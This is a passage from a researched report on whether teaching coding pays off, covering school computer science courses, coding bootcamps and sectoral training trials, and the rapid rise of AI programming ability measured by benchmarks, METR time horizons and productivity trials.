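Poorer and Black students who took a computer science course gained at least as much as others, and girls gained more in earnings, though not in degrees. Most of the differences between groups are too uncertain to rely on. Girls and poorer students were somewhat less likely to take the new courses. Black and white students in these schools took them at about the same rate, but one of the researchers told Young (2024), in *Computer Science Course Offerings in High School Spur More Students to Coding*, that across Maryland the students who enrol are more often white,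 male and good at mathematics. An optional course is therefore unlikely to close the gaps by itself. Ganelin and Dee (2025), in *New Advanced Placement course designed to broaden access promotes participation*, found that a national introductory college-level course redesigned to attract a wider range of students can help.

The 8 percent rise in earnings is harder to believe than the rise in degrees. Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2026) emphasise in *How High School Computer Science Courses Affect College Majors and Early-Career Earnings* that it is an average over everyone in the schools that added a course, and most of those students never took one. Average earnings at 24 were about $22,900, so 8 percent is roughly $1,800 per student, or $1.8 million for every 1,000. Among the students whose earnings the researchers could follow, the new courses had drawn in only about 26 extra students per 1,000.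 If those 26 accounted for the whole gain, each would have had to earn about $70,000 a year more, at an age when few of them had a computer science degree.

Part of the gain might have gone to classmates who never took the course, but other changes in the same schools, or chance, are likelier explanations. The margin of error for the gain runs from about 1 to 15 percent. Before the courses began, age-23 earnings already seemed to be rising slightly among former students of the schools that added them, relative to those from other schools.

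The results may also not hold for students now. The sample covers 50,507 students in 58 schools who started high school between 2008–09 and 2016–17. The study had to leave out schools that already taught any computing by 2013, so the remaining schools had poorer students and lower test scores than Maryland as a whole. Only the earliest students to get a course had reached 24 when the data ended, in about 2021 or 2022. They started work when software employers were hiring fast, before AI could write much code and before the recent fall in computing enrolment. In 2022 the median computing job paid $100,530, compared with $44,670 for jobs outside science and technology. Moving a student from history to computer science raises earnings only as long as a similar pay gap lasts.

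The results also come from students who chose the course when it became available, so they provide little evidence about states that require everyone to take it. Liu and colleagues list the effect of such requirements as a question for future research.

### Does learning to code improve reasoning?

Supporters of coding for every child also make an argument that doesn't depend on the job market. They say programming teaches children to break problems into steps and reason precisely, and that these habits carry over to other subjects. Psychologists call this carryover *transfer*. If transfer is strong, coding would be worth teaching even to children who will never program for a living.

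The idea goes back to the 1980s, when many American schools taught Logo, a programming language for children. The psychologists Roy Pea and Midian Kurland found that pupils who had studied Logo for a year planned a set of classroom chores no better than pupils who had not.

Later research is more favourable. Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros combined the results of 105 studies in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (2019). On average, pupils who learned to program scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on other tests than pupils who did not, enough to lift a middling pupil above roughly two thirds of the comparison group. The gain was 0.75 on tests close to programming and 0.47 on more distant skills. Among the more distant skills, it was larger for creative thinking and mathematics than for reasoning, and smallest for school achievement and literacy.

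These averages probably overstate the benefits of coding. The gains were smaller when the comparison pupils received other lessons instead of no extra teaching, and published studies reported larger gains than unpublished ones. The comparison with other lessons matters most to schools, because an hour of coding has to replace an hour of something else.

ScratchMaths, a randomized trial in England, tested the argument more directly. More than 100 primary schools took part, and a lottery decided which of them would spend two years using Scratch, a visual programming language, to teach mathematical ideas to children aged 9 to 11. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the trial, reported a small gain on a test of computational thinking after the first year but no gain in the national mathematics tests at the end of the second. If coding lessons designed to teach mathematics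 did not raise mathematics scores, ordinary coding lessons are unlikely to do much for subjects less related to coding.

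## 2012 to 2026: what coding bootcamps and tech retraining did for earnings

Teaching programming in schools takes years to affect the labour market. Adults who believed the forecasts of a programmer shortage could retrain more quickly at a coding bootcamp, a short, intensive course that promises to make beginners employable as programmers. American companies began selling these courses around 2012, and providers in other countries soon copied them.

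### The model and its price

*Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, a World Bank report by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues, describes courses of 12 to 24 weeks in which students learn by building software. The founders are typically technology entrepreneurs who know which local firms are hiring, and they update the curriculum as employers' needs change. Bootcamps focus on practical programming and leave out much of the theory in a computer science degree.

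Most bootcamp students enroll well after leaving school. Eggleston (2020) surveyed 3,043 graduates of 101 schools for the *2020 Coding Bootcamp Alumni Outcomes & Demographics Report*, published by Course Report, a website that lists and reviews bootcamps. Their average age was 31, they had about seven years of work experience, and nearly three quarters already held a bachelor's degree or higher. Tuition averaged $14,214, and most students paid from savings, loans or family money.

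Seven percent used an income-share agreement, under which a student pays no tuition up front and later pays a fixed share of their earnings for a fixed period. Another 13 percent deferred their tuition until they found a job. The best-known seller of income-share agreements was Lambda School, one of the 101 schools in the survey. Its graduates owed 17 percent of their pre-tax pay for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000, if they earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job. A graduate earning $69,079, the average first salary in the survey, would have paid about $23,500, compared with a median tuition of $17,000 for students who used such agreements.

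These contracts protect students who never find a well-paid job, but don't replace the wages they lose while studying. They are also supposed to give the school a reason to teach well, because it earns nothing from students who fail. But Lambda School sold many of its contracts to investors, which weakened that incentive.

### Why placement rates mislead

Bootcamps advertise their placement rates, the share of students who find work. Mulas and colleagues cite rates of 60 to 100 percent. Even an accurate rate can be poor evidence that the course helped anyone.

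In Eggleston's survey of graduates, 79 percent of respondents had worked in a job that used their new skills, and average pay had risen 56 percent, from $44,350 to $69,079. But the survey excluded people who dropped out. The schools helped distribute it, replies were voluntary, and respondents could win a $500 gift card. Eggleston doesn't give the number of graduates invited, so the response rate can't be calculated. Graduates with good jobs were probably more likely to reply.

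Eggleston also carried over about 60 percent of the replies in the 2020 results from the 2018 and 2019 surveys. Among 2020 graduates, only 57 percent had used their new skills in a job and 32 percent were unemployed. Many had finished only recently, during the pandemic, so these figures are probably too pessimistic, but they are much worse than the headline result.

Suppose 100 people start a course and 75 finish it. Forty of those reply to a survey, and 32 of the 40 have programming jobs. The school can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80 percent, although it knows of only 32 jobs among the 100 who enrolled. If ten of the 32 would have found similar work without the course, only 22 people got their jobs because of it.

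The pay figures have a similar problem, because people in their early thirties often get a raise when they change jobs, with or without a course. Some students also enrolled at a low point in their careers, and 18 percent had been unemployed. Average reported pay tripled among graduates who had earned $30,000 or less before the course, but fell 4 percent among those who had earned more than $60,000.

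Some schools published false figures. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, acted against Lambda School, by then renamed BloomTech. The school had advertised that 71 to 86 percent of its students found jobs within six months, while its reports to investors showed rates close to 50 percent and sometimes as low as 30 percent. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, had also boasted of a 100 percent job placement rate for a group of only one student.

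The bureau also concluded that the income-share agreements were loans, with an average finance charge of about $4,000, although the school had told students they were not taking on debt. It permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. The fines totaled about $164,000, or roughly $15 for each of the 11,000 or more agreements the school had issued.

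### Two lotteries in Latin America

To measure what a course adds, researchers need to compare people who took it with similar people who did not. Four studies of coding courses make this comparison.

| Course | When people trained | People studied | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín, Colombia | May–August 2016 | 281 | Applicants not chosen in a lottery |
| Buenos Aires and Bogotá | 2019 | 803 | Applicants not chosen in a lottery |
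| LaunchCode, St. Louis (income records) | 2017–19 | 2,141 | Applicants the programme rejected |
| LaunchCode, St. Louis (survey) | 2017–20 | 1,006 | Applicants the programme rejected |

In Medellín, the World Bank and the city's innovation agency paid most or all of the fees for a 12-week course for people aged 18 to 28. More than four in five of them were out of work. Of 903 applicants, 417 met the requirements, and a lottery assigned the 120 places. The course taught web programming in languages the provider chose to suit local employers.

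Six to seven months after the course, Mulas and colleagues found no clear effect on anything they measured. Trained people were about half a percentage point more likely to have a job than the comparison group, and there were no significant effects on job satisfaction, benefits, job quality, starting a business or determination. Trained people were about 16 percentage points less likely to drop out of other studies, but the sample was so small that a gap of that size could be due to chance.

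This is weak evidence that bootcamps fail, because by the researchers' calculation the trial could reliably detect only employment gains of about 13 percentage points or more. Many participants also went back to college after the course, so six months was probably too soon to judge the course's effect on their careers.

The lottery also went wrong. About 140 people turned down a place, often because they had little notice or lived too far from the classroom. The organisers offered their places to others from a random list and left those who had refused out of the comparison, so the trained group contained only people willing to attend, while the comparison group included some who would have refused. A sounder analysis would have measured the *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being offered a place, including everyone who refused or dropped out.

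Other problems made the course a poor test of the model. The provider never ran the planned sessions on teamwork and other social skills, and thieves robbed several students on their way to class until the city arranged police escorts. The report also gives the same estimates for starting a business and for getting a high-quality job, so at least one set is probably wrong. Its executive summary suggests that bootcamps may help people get high-quality jobs, but the trial's results do not support this.

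The course tested in the second lottery had better results. *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, 2021) studied a part-time course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. According to the trial's registry entry (Aramburu, 2020), a computer chose 402 of 803 eligible applicants to receive a scholarship worth 60 to 80 percent of the fee, and the other 401 formed the comparison group. The course took 170 hours over four months. It taught students to build complex web pages, helped them with job applications and gave them access to a job bank.

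Shortly after the course, the women who won a scholarship had better coding skills and were more likely to work in technology. Aramburu and colleagues also found that technology jobs were more likely than others to offer flexible hours and work from home, and had more satisfied workers. The women offered the course coped better with the job market in the first months of the pandemic. The researchers interpret these results as an improvement in job quality, not a rise in pay.

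This is the best evidence that a coding course alone can move beginners into technology, though the follow-up was short. The researchers registered the trial in March 2020, about three months after the last course ended, so registration did less than usual to prevent them from choosing outcomes after seeing some of the data. The course cost students little and took 10.5 hours a week, while a typical American bootcamp costs $14,000 and requires students to stop working.

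### LaunchCode in St. Louis

The most detailed American evidence concerns LaunchCode, a non-profit founded in 2013. Its main programme is free. Students take evening classes for 20 weeks, and those who finish can apply for a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks with a local employer. Employers' payments for the apprentices help cover the cost of the classes.

LaunchCode relied heavily on an online problem-solving test, rather than a lottery, to choose students. Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes*, used the test scores to estimate the effect of admission. They predicted from the scores who would be admitted, then used a credit bureau's records to measure how income varied with predicted admission, controlling for earlier income, age, education, sex and race.

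This method, which economists call an *instrumental variable*, works only if the test score affects later income solely through admission. If people who do well on the test would have earned more anyway, the method overstates the course's effect. Jabbari and colleagues argue that applicants' scores were too modest to get them technology jobs without training. That may be true, but good problem-solvers can also earn more in many other jobs.

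Six months after the course began, admitted applicants earned about $4,400 less than rejected ones, probably because some had cut their hours or moved into low-paid apprenticeships. After four years they earned $8,831 more, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about $1,600 to a gain of about $19,200, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

Jabbari and colleagues also compared students according to how far they got. They gave more weight to rejected applicants who resembled the students in age, education, earlier income and other respects.

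| Group | Income after four years, compared with rejected applicants |
|---|---|
| Finished the classes only | +$3,375 |
| Finished the classes and an apprenticeship | +$6,710 |

These gains are smaller than the $8,831 for everyone admitted, a group that includes dropouts. The two methods weight slightly different groups of people, but the average gain for everyone admitted should not normally exceed the gain for the most successful group. The most likely explanation is that the test score partly measures ability, which would make the $8,831 estimate too high.

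The figure for apprentices may also be too high, because employers chose which students to take on and probably chose those who would have done well anyway. Even after the weighting, apprentices' average entrance test score was 71, compared with 56 for rejected applicants. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot establish cause and effect.

An earlier study of the same programme, Jabbari, Chun and colleagues' *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility* (2025), used a survey instead of income records. Like the later study, it used test scores to estimate the effect of admission, and it found that admission raised both earnings and the chance of having a STEM job. The researchers' summary of the survey for Brookings, *Apprenticeships increase employment, earnings, and optimism in the technology sector*, gives average incomes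 of $45,669 for admitted applicants and $41,386 for rejected ones, and puts their chances of working in STEM at 81.5 percent and 72.8 percent respectively.

In the income records, however, admitted applicants were not clearly more likely to have a STEM job at any point in four years, and after three years they seemed slightly less likely to have one. Only the comparison by stage of the programme showed a gain, about 3 percentage points for people who finished the classes, with or without an apprenticeship.

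The two studies disagree partly because they measure STEM work differently. The credit bureau's data include people's employers but not their occupations, so the researchers counted anyone whose employer provides professional, scientific or technical services. That category includes law firms and advertising agencies but excludes programmers at banks and hospitals. By this measure, 13 percent of rejected applicants were in STEM six months after the course began, compared with the 73 percent in the survey. The credit bureau's data are therefore almost useless for judging whether LaunchCode produced programmers. The survey's question was better, but replying was voluntary, and people with technology jobs may have been more willing to reply.

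Both studies found larger gains among apprentices. In the survey, people who completed an apprenticeship earned $66,406 on average, compared with $41,242 for applicants LaunchCode had rejected. People who finished only the classes earned no more than rejected applicants. Some of the apprentices' advantage must come from employers choosing the best students. Survey respondents who dropped out were less likely to work in STEM than rejected applicants, 55 percent against 75 percent. Starting a free evening course is unlikely to have harmed their prospects that much, so the groups probably differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

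Interviews with 23 students and three instructors suggest how an apprenticeship might help. One student finished a six-month contract and was then hired for the job he was already doing. The employer had already seen his work, so hiring him carried little risk. Former students already at a firm also answered questions that new apprentices were embarrassed to ask senior colleagues. But LaunchCode did not have enough apprenticeships for everyone who finished the classes. One student said some of her classmates had been waiting for about five months, and another student gave up waiting and found a technology job himself.

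Women who completed an apprenticeship earned $14,230 more after four years than women LaunchCode had rejected, while men's incomes hardly differed between the two groups. Apprentices in the second-lowest quarter of previous income gained most, and those in the lowest quarter gained nothing. These groups are small, so the differences are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that the poorest applicants benefit most.

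### The training programmes with the largest gains

The strongest results come from *sectoral* programmes, which train people for a particular industry, such as health care, manufacturing or information technology (IT), and mostly teach subjects other than coding. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed four randomized trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* The trials had 6,465 participants, most of them Black or Hispanic and without a degree. In the three trials that followed people longest, participants still earned 12 to 34 percent more than the comparison group in the latest year of data. Gains from earlier American training programmes had usually faded, and general federal retraining has a mixed record.

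Per Scholas, a non-profit that offers free full-time IT training, took part in two of the four trials. People who entered around 2004 earned 35 percent more than the comparison group in the second year, and those who entered around 2012 earned 26 percent more. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helps fund the programme's expansion, puts the later group's gain at about 20 percent after some six years. The two trials produced similar results despite different students and a revised curriculum, which is rare for a training programme.

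Year Up serves people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. They train in IT or finance for six months, then intern for six months, often at a large company. Arnold Ventures' evidence review, which describes Year Up despite being titled *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, covers a trial with 2,544 young adults at eight sites. In the seventh year, those offered a place earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than the comparison group. Katz and colleagues report gains of 41 percent in the third year and 34 percent in the fifth. Although the percentage gain fell, the review found no sign that the effect was diminishing, probably because the dollar gain held up while the comparison group's pay rose.

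Based on these figures, the comparison group earned about $27,500 in the seventh year, and those offered a place earned about $35,800. Year Up substantially raised the earnings of low-paid young people, but most of them still did not earn a software developer's salary.

### What these programmes do differently

Per Scholas and Year Up choose their students carefully. In 2019, Per Scholas received 1,700 applications for about 500 places in New York. In the later trial, applicants needed a high school diploma or its equivalent, and interviewers assessed whether they were motivated enough to finish. The lotteries included only applicants who had passed this screening, so it does not explain the gains, but the results may not apply to people the programmes would turn away.

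Per Scholas and Year Up also help students with problems outside IT. Per Scholas has emergency money for students who lose their housing, and its staff help students find interview clothes. Year Up pays students $150 a week during training and $220 a week during the internship. A commercial bootcamp usually charges its students during months when they have little or no income.

Both programmes work closely with employers. Per Scholas can change a course within weeks when firms need different skills, and it helps graduates find jobs and advance in them. At Year Up, employers pay $16,700 of the $28,290 that each student costs in return for interns, which gives them some reason to want the training to work. By contrast, only 20 percent of the graduates in Eggleston's bootcamp survey said their school had offered an apprenticeship or internship, though 93 percent had received help with their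 résumés.

Katz and colleagues studied how the WorkAdvance programmes raised pay. Participants earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs, rather than because more of them worked. The programmes more than doubled the share of people working in the targeted industries. Two sites moved from quick job placement to more training at the start, and the changes in their results suggest that the training itself mattered, not just the screening and the introductions to employers.

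Katz and colleagues think this is partly because firms provide too little training of this kind. A firm that teaches a worker a widely useful skill may lose that worker to a rival, so it has little reason to pay for the training. A non-profit can fill the gap by teaching such skills and awarding a recognised certificate, which also lets people without a degree prove what they can do.

The model does not always work. St. Nick's Alliance ran the WorkAdvance programme in New York to train people for environmental clean-up jobs and produced little gain in earnings, while Per Scholas did well using the same model for IT training. The choice of industry and the provider's experience may both matter, but the trial had only four sites and can't separate their effects.

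A lottery also can't show whether training only moved people ahead of others in the queue for jobs that the 1966 Commission described. If employers had unfilled posts, as many said they did in IT, trained people's gains were more likely to benefit the economy too.

### Public money and closures

Governments have tried to get better value from bootcamps by paying for results. From 2019 to 2024, the US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a pilot scheme called VET TEC that sent veterans on technology courses. It paid the school a quarter of the tuition when a veteran enrolled, a quarter on completion and the remaining half only if the veteran found suitable work. England's Skills Bootcamps, which started in 2020, offer adults courses of up to 16 weeks in digital skills and in trades such as construction, with a job interview at the end. Part of the provider's payment also depends on learners'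 outcomes.

Payment by results makes it harder for a school to profit from students who fail. But it also rewards schools for admitting people who would have found a good job anyway, such as graduates with work experience. Officials cannot tell from the number of jobs found what the public money achieved unless they also compare participants with similar people who did not take part. Sectoral programmes could show their value this way because they assigned places by lottery.

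Students also risk choosing a school that later closes. Six of the 101 schools in Eggleston's survey had closed by the time Course Report published the list, including Dev Bootcamp, one of the first coding bootcamps. In December 2024 the education company 2U, which ran bootcamps under the names of many universities, announced that it would stop offering them. When a school closes, its graduates lose its help finding jobs, and their certificates may lose some value.

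### How long a course takes to pay for itself

The cost of a course includes the pay a student loses while taking it as well as the tuition. Suppose, for illustration, that the two total $30,000 and the course raises earnings by $8,000 a year. The student recovers the cost in 30,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.75 years, if the gain lasts that long.

A total cost of $30,000 is realistic for someone who leaves a job to study full-time. In Eggleston's survey, tuition averaged $14,214 and students' previous salaries averaged $44,350. According to Jabbari and colleagues, the average in-person bootcamp lasted 14.4 weeks, so a student on that salary would have lost about $12,300 in pay. One month of job-hunting adds about $3,700, for a total of about $30,200.

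The assumed gain matters more. The table applies the same $30,000 to four estimates.

| Annual gain | Source of the figure | Years to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $24,729 | Rise in average pay in Eggleston's survey, with no comparison group | 1.2 |
| $8,000 | Illustration | 3.75 |
| $6,710 | LaunchCode students who completed an apprenticeship | 4.5 |
| $3,375 | LaunchCode students who finished only the classes | 8.9 |

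LaunchCode's students recovered their costs much sooner because the classes were free and took place in the evening. The last two rows apply the same gains to a hypothetical full-time commercial bootcamp. A school that advertises the pay rise in the first row encourages students to expect to recover their costs within 15 months, when the better evidence suggests several years.

The gain should also be averaged over everyone who enrols, including those who drop out, because students cannot know in advance whether they will benefit. If half the students gain $8,000 a year and the other half gain nothing, the average is $4,000 and the break-even time doubles to 7.5 years. Taxes on the extra earnings and interest on a loan would lengthen it further.

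Nearly all the people in these studies trained before AI could program well. The coding students took their courses between 2016 and 2020, and those in the Per Scholas and Year Up trials had started by 2014. Even the LaunchCode income records stop by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The gains from coding courses depended on employers hiring beginners to write fairly simple code, and the studies can't show whether employers still will. The evidence for internships and close ties with employers is less tied to one skill, but Year Up and Per Scholas also prepared people for entry-level office and IT jobs, which AI may also change.

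## 2021 to 2026: how good AI became at programming, and who foresaw it

The adults who trained at LaunchCode between 2017 and 2020 learned to write simple code shortly before AI could. In June 2021 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. It ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. The programmer still had to decide what to build and check that each suggestion worked.

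### From single lines to a week of work

Fixing a bug in a large program is harder than completing a line of code, because the programmer first has to find the cause. SWE-bench, a test published in 2023, uses real bugs reported in open-source software. An AI system receives the bug report and the code, and succeeds if its fix passes automatic tests. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the best system fixed 4.4 percent of the bugs in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024.

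METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then calculates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
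| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns that the true time horizon for Opus 4.6 could be from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only guessed how long people would take on some of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months.

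The same multiple in the table can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise after GPT-4 was easier than it looks, but the later rise from hours to a week was not.

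Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, wrote about 4 percent of the changes recorded on GitHub in early 2026, according to METR (2026). That figure excludes code from other companies' agents.

### Where AI still falls short

A model with a 12-hour time horizon fails at half the tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about an hour. The shorter figure would matter more to an employer who needs dependable work.

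Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the implied length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. These ratios are rough because he derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

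AI does worst on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR picked tasks relevant to automating AI research, so the results are only indirect evidence about everyday programming. But developers need judgement too, for instance when deciding which of several workable designs will be easiest to maintain.

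### The parts of a developer's job that are not code

Besides writing code, developers design software, test changes, review colleagues' code, agree priorities with managers, release new versions and deal with failures. Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of the process of producing software.

Suppose a software team spends 30 of every 100 hours writing code. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the same work takes 85 hours, and the team can produce about 18 percent more in the same time. If AI wrote the code instantly, the work would still take 70 hours, and the team could produce at most 43 percent more. Output can grow further only if AI also speeds up the work done in the other 70 hours.

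Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who did and did not use AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More new software reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and the more independent agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With agents, the delay came from code review, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A firm can fix part of this by hiring reviewers or using AI to review, but somebody has to know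 enough programming to judge the result.

### How much faster programmers work with AI

Randomized trials can measure the effect on speed directly, but the tools have changed faster than researchers can test them.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Effect on time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial, published 2023 | 95 freelancers | Copilot or no AI | 56% less |
| METR, February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | AI or no AI | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
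| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | AI or no AI | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | AI or no AI | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

In the Copilot trial, Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript from scratch, a short and well-defined task. In their 2025 review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues report that Copilot did not measurably lower the quality of the code and that less experienced programmers gained most. Across the review's experiments on many kinds of work, gains were 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings but 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces.

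METR chose harder conditions. The developers in its study worked on open-source projects they knew well, where a newcomer, human or AI, would lack much of the background. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They were slower with it, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This is strong evidence that programmers' own estimates are unreliable, which casts doubt on the many surveys that rely on them.

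When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the result tended in the opposite direction, but METR considers the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

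Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the nine, the trial will show no gain. METR thinks its later estimates are probably too low for this reason, though it also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Tasks were also hard to time because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

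METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows how quickly the tools are improving, but it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

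The Copilot trial and METR's early-2025 trial are both too old to show how much current tools help. Copilot only completed code at the time, and METR ran its trial before agents could handle jobs of several hours. No trial discussed here reliably measures how much programmers gain from the agents of late 2026.

### Why programming came early

Programmers had put enormous amounts of code online, often with descriptions of what it was for and records of how they had corrected it. Models that learn from text could therefore learn programming from examples, as they learned English.

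A computer can also check much programming work. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt a task many times and adjust it so that successful approaches become more likely. For a program, success can mean passing a set of tests, which a computer can run in seconds without a human judge. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Developers cannot train a model this way to choose a good product strategy, because the result may take years to appear and people may disagree about it.

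Programming also takes place entirely on a screen, so an agent can read the files, run the program, see the error message and try again, using the same tools as a person. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) contrasts this kind of work with a plumber's. A language model can arrange the visit and send the invoice, but no machine in use can crawl under the sink.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 list of obstacles to automation led to almost the opposite expectation. Handling objects is still hard to automate, but that never protected programmers. Originality was supposed to protect creative technical work, but much programming is adapting known solutions, and a model can try many of them. Social intelligence matters when a developer works out what a customer wants, but less once the goal is clear. However, Frey and Osborne also wrote in the same paper that large collections of code might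 eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification.

### How the exposure measures ranked programmers

Their scores did not reflect that foresight. Computer programmers received a 0.48 probability of automation, while software developers received 0.04 if they wrote applications and 0.13 if they wrote systems software. A student who consulted the scores in 2013 would have concluded that software development was among the safer careers.

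Later researchers used other methods. Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with O*NET's descriptions of tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues asked specialists how fast AI was improving at applications such as image recognition, then asked online workers which human abilities each application involved. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, an OpenAI-led team, judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The last column, from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, is positive where better-paid occupations had higher scores and negative where they had lower ones.

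| Measure | Where computing jobs ranked | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Programmers in the middle, developers low | −0.56 |
| Webb, 2020 | Among the highest groups | +0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018–21 | Among the highest groups | +0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Among the highest groups | +0.42 |

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also averaged seven measures into one index. Computer programmers came fourth of all occupations, at 0.73, behind data-entry keyers, atmospheric scientists and credit analysts.

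Webb's and Felten's early scores, which predate Copilot, gave some warning, but neither set was a forecast that AI would write software. Webb's five highest-scoring occupations also included marine engineers and operators of water treatment plants. Eloundou and colleagues found more specifically that jobs requiring programming skills were highly exposed, but Copilot was already on sale by then.

Their scores are now dated too, because they describe what a model of early 2023 could do, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores*. When other researchers repeated the method with three newer models as judges, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that employment studies were still using the 2023 scores in 2026.

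The totals also depend on how much credit to give tasks that a language model could speed up only with extra software, and no data can settle that. Eloundou and colleagues gave these tasks half credit, and gave full credit to tasks that a model could speed up alone. If 40 percent of an occupation's tasks are of each kind, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The score would be 0.4 if the tasks needing extra software got no credit, and 0.8 if they got full credit.

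### Why the ranking reversed

Gao and Huang traced the reversal by splitting 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, grouping the steps by meaning, and applying scores from different years to the groups.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work with tools | 0.703 | 0.058 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.654 | 0.035 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.504 |
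| Analysing data | 0.340 | 0.601 |

They explain the change with a formula:

exposure = Σ ωₖ × Ψₖ × Γₖ

Here ωₖ is the share of the work that is of type k, which can be language, perception, physical handling, or dealing with people and taking responsibility. Ψₖ is how well current technology does that type of work, and Γₖ is how willing institutions are to let technology do it. Planning and design is 95 percent language work, while hands-on work is 56 percent physical and only 15 percent language. When AI improved at language much faster than robots improved at handling objects, exposure moved from hands-on work to planning and design, though the work itself had changed little. Gao and Huang offer the formula as a way to organise the results, not as a tested model.

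Part of the reversal comes from differences in what the scores measure. Frey and Osborne included robots, while most newer measures consider only AI software, and some treat physical tasks as unexposed by definition. The reversal also applies mainly to occupations at the extremes; across all occupations, the 2013 and 2026 scores are almost unrelated. Language models, not workers, wrote the descriptions of the small steps. But Felten's scores, which involved no language model, already placed planning above hands-on work, so the newer method doesn't fully explain the change.

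For education policy, the most useful finding is that such a ranking can go out of date. Gao and Huang note that advice based on the 2013 scores would have steered people towards the kinds of work that are now most exposed. Moving children from manual trades into software would have fit that advice. If robots improve as quickly as language models did, advice based on today's scores could fail in the same way.

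Even specialists have underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too low, and by November the best models had a time horizon of about a working week.

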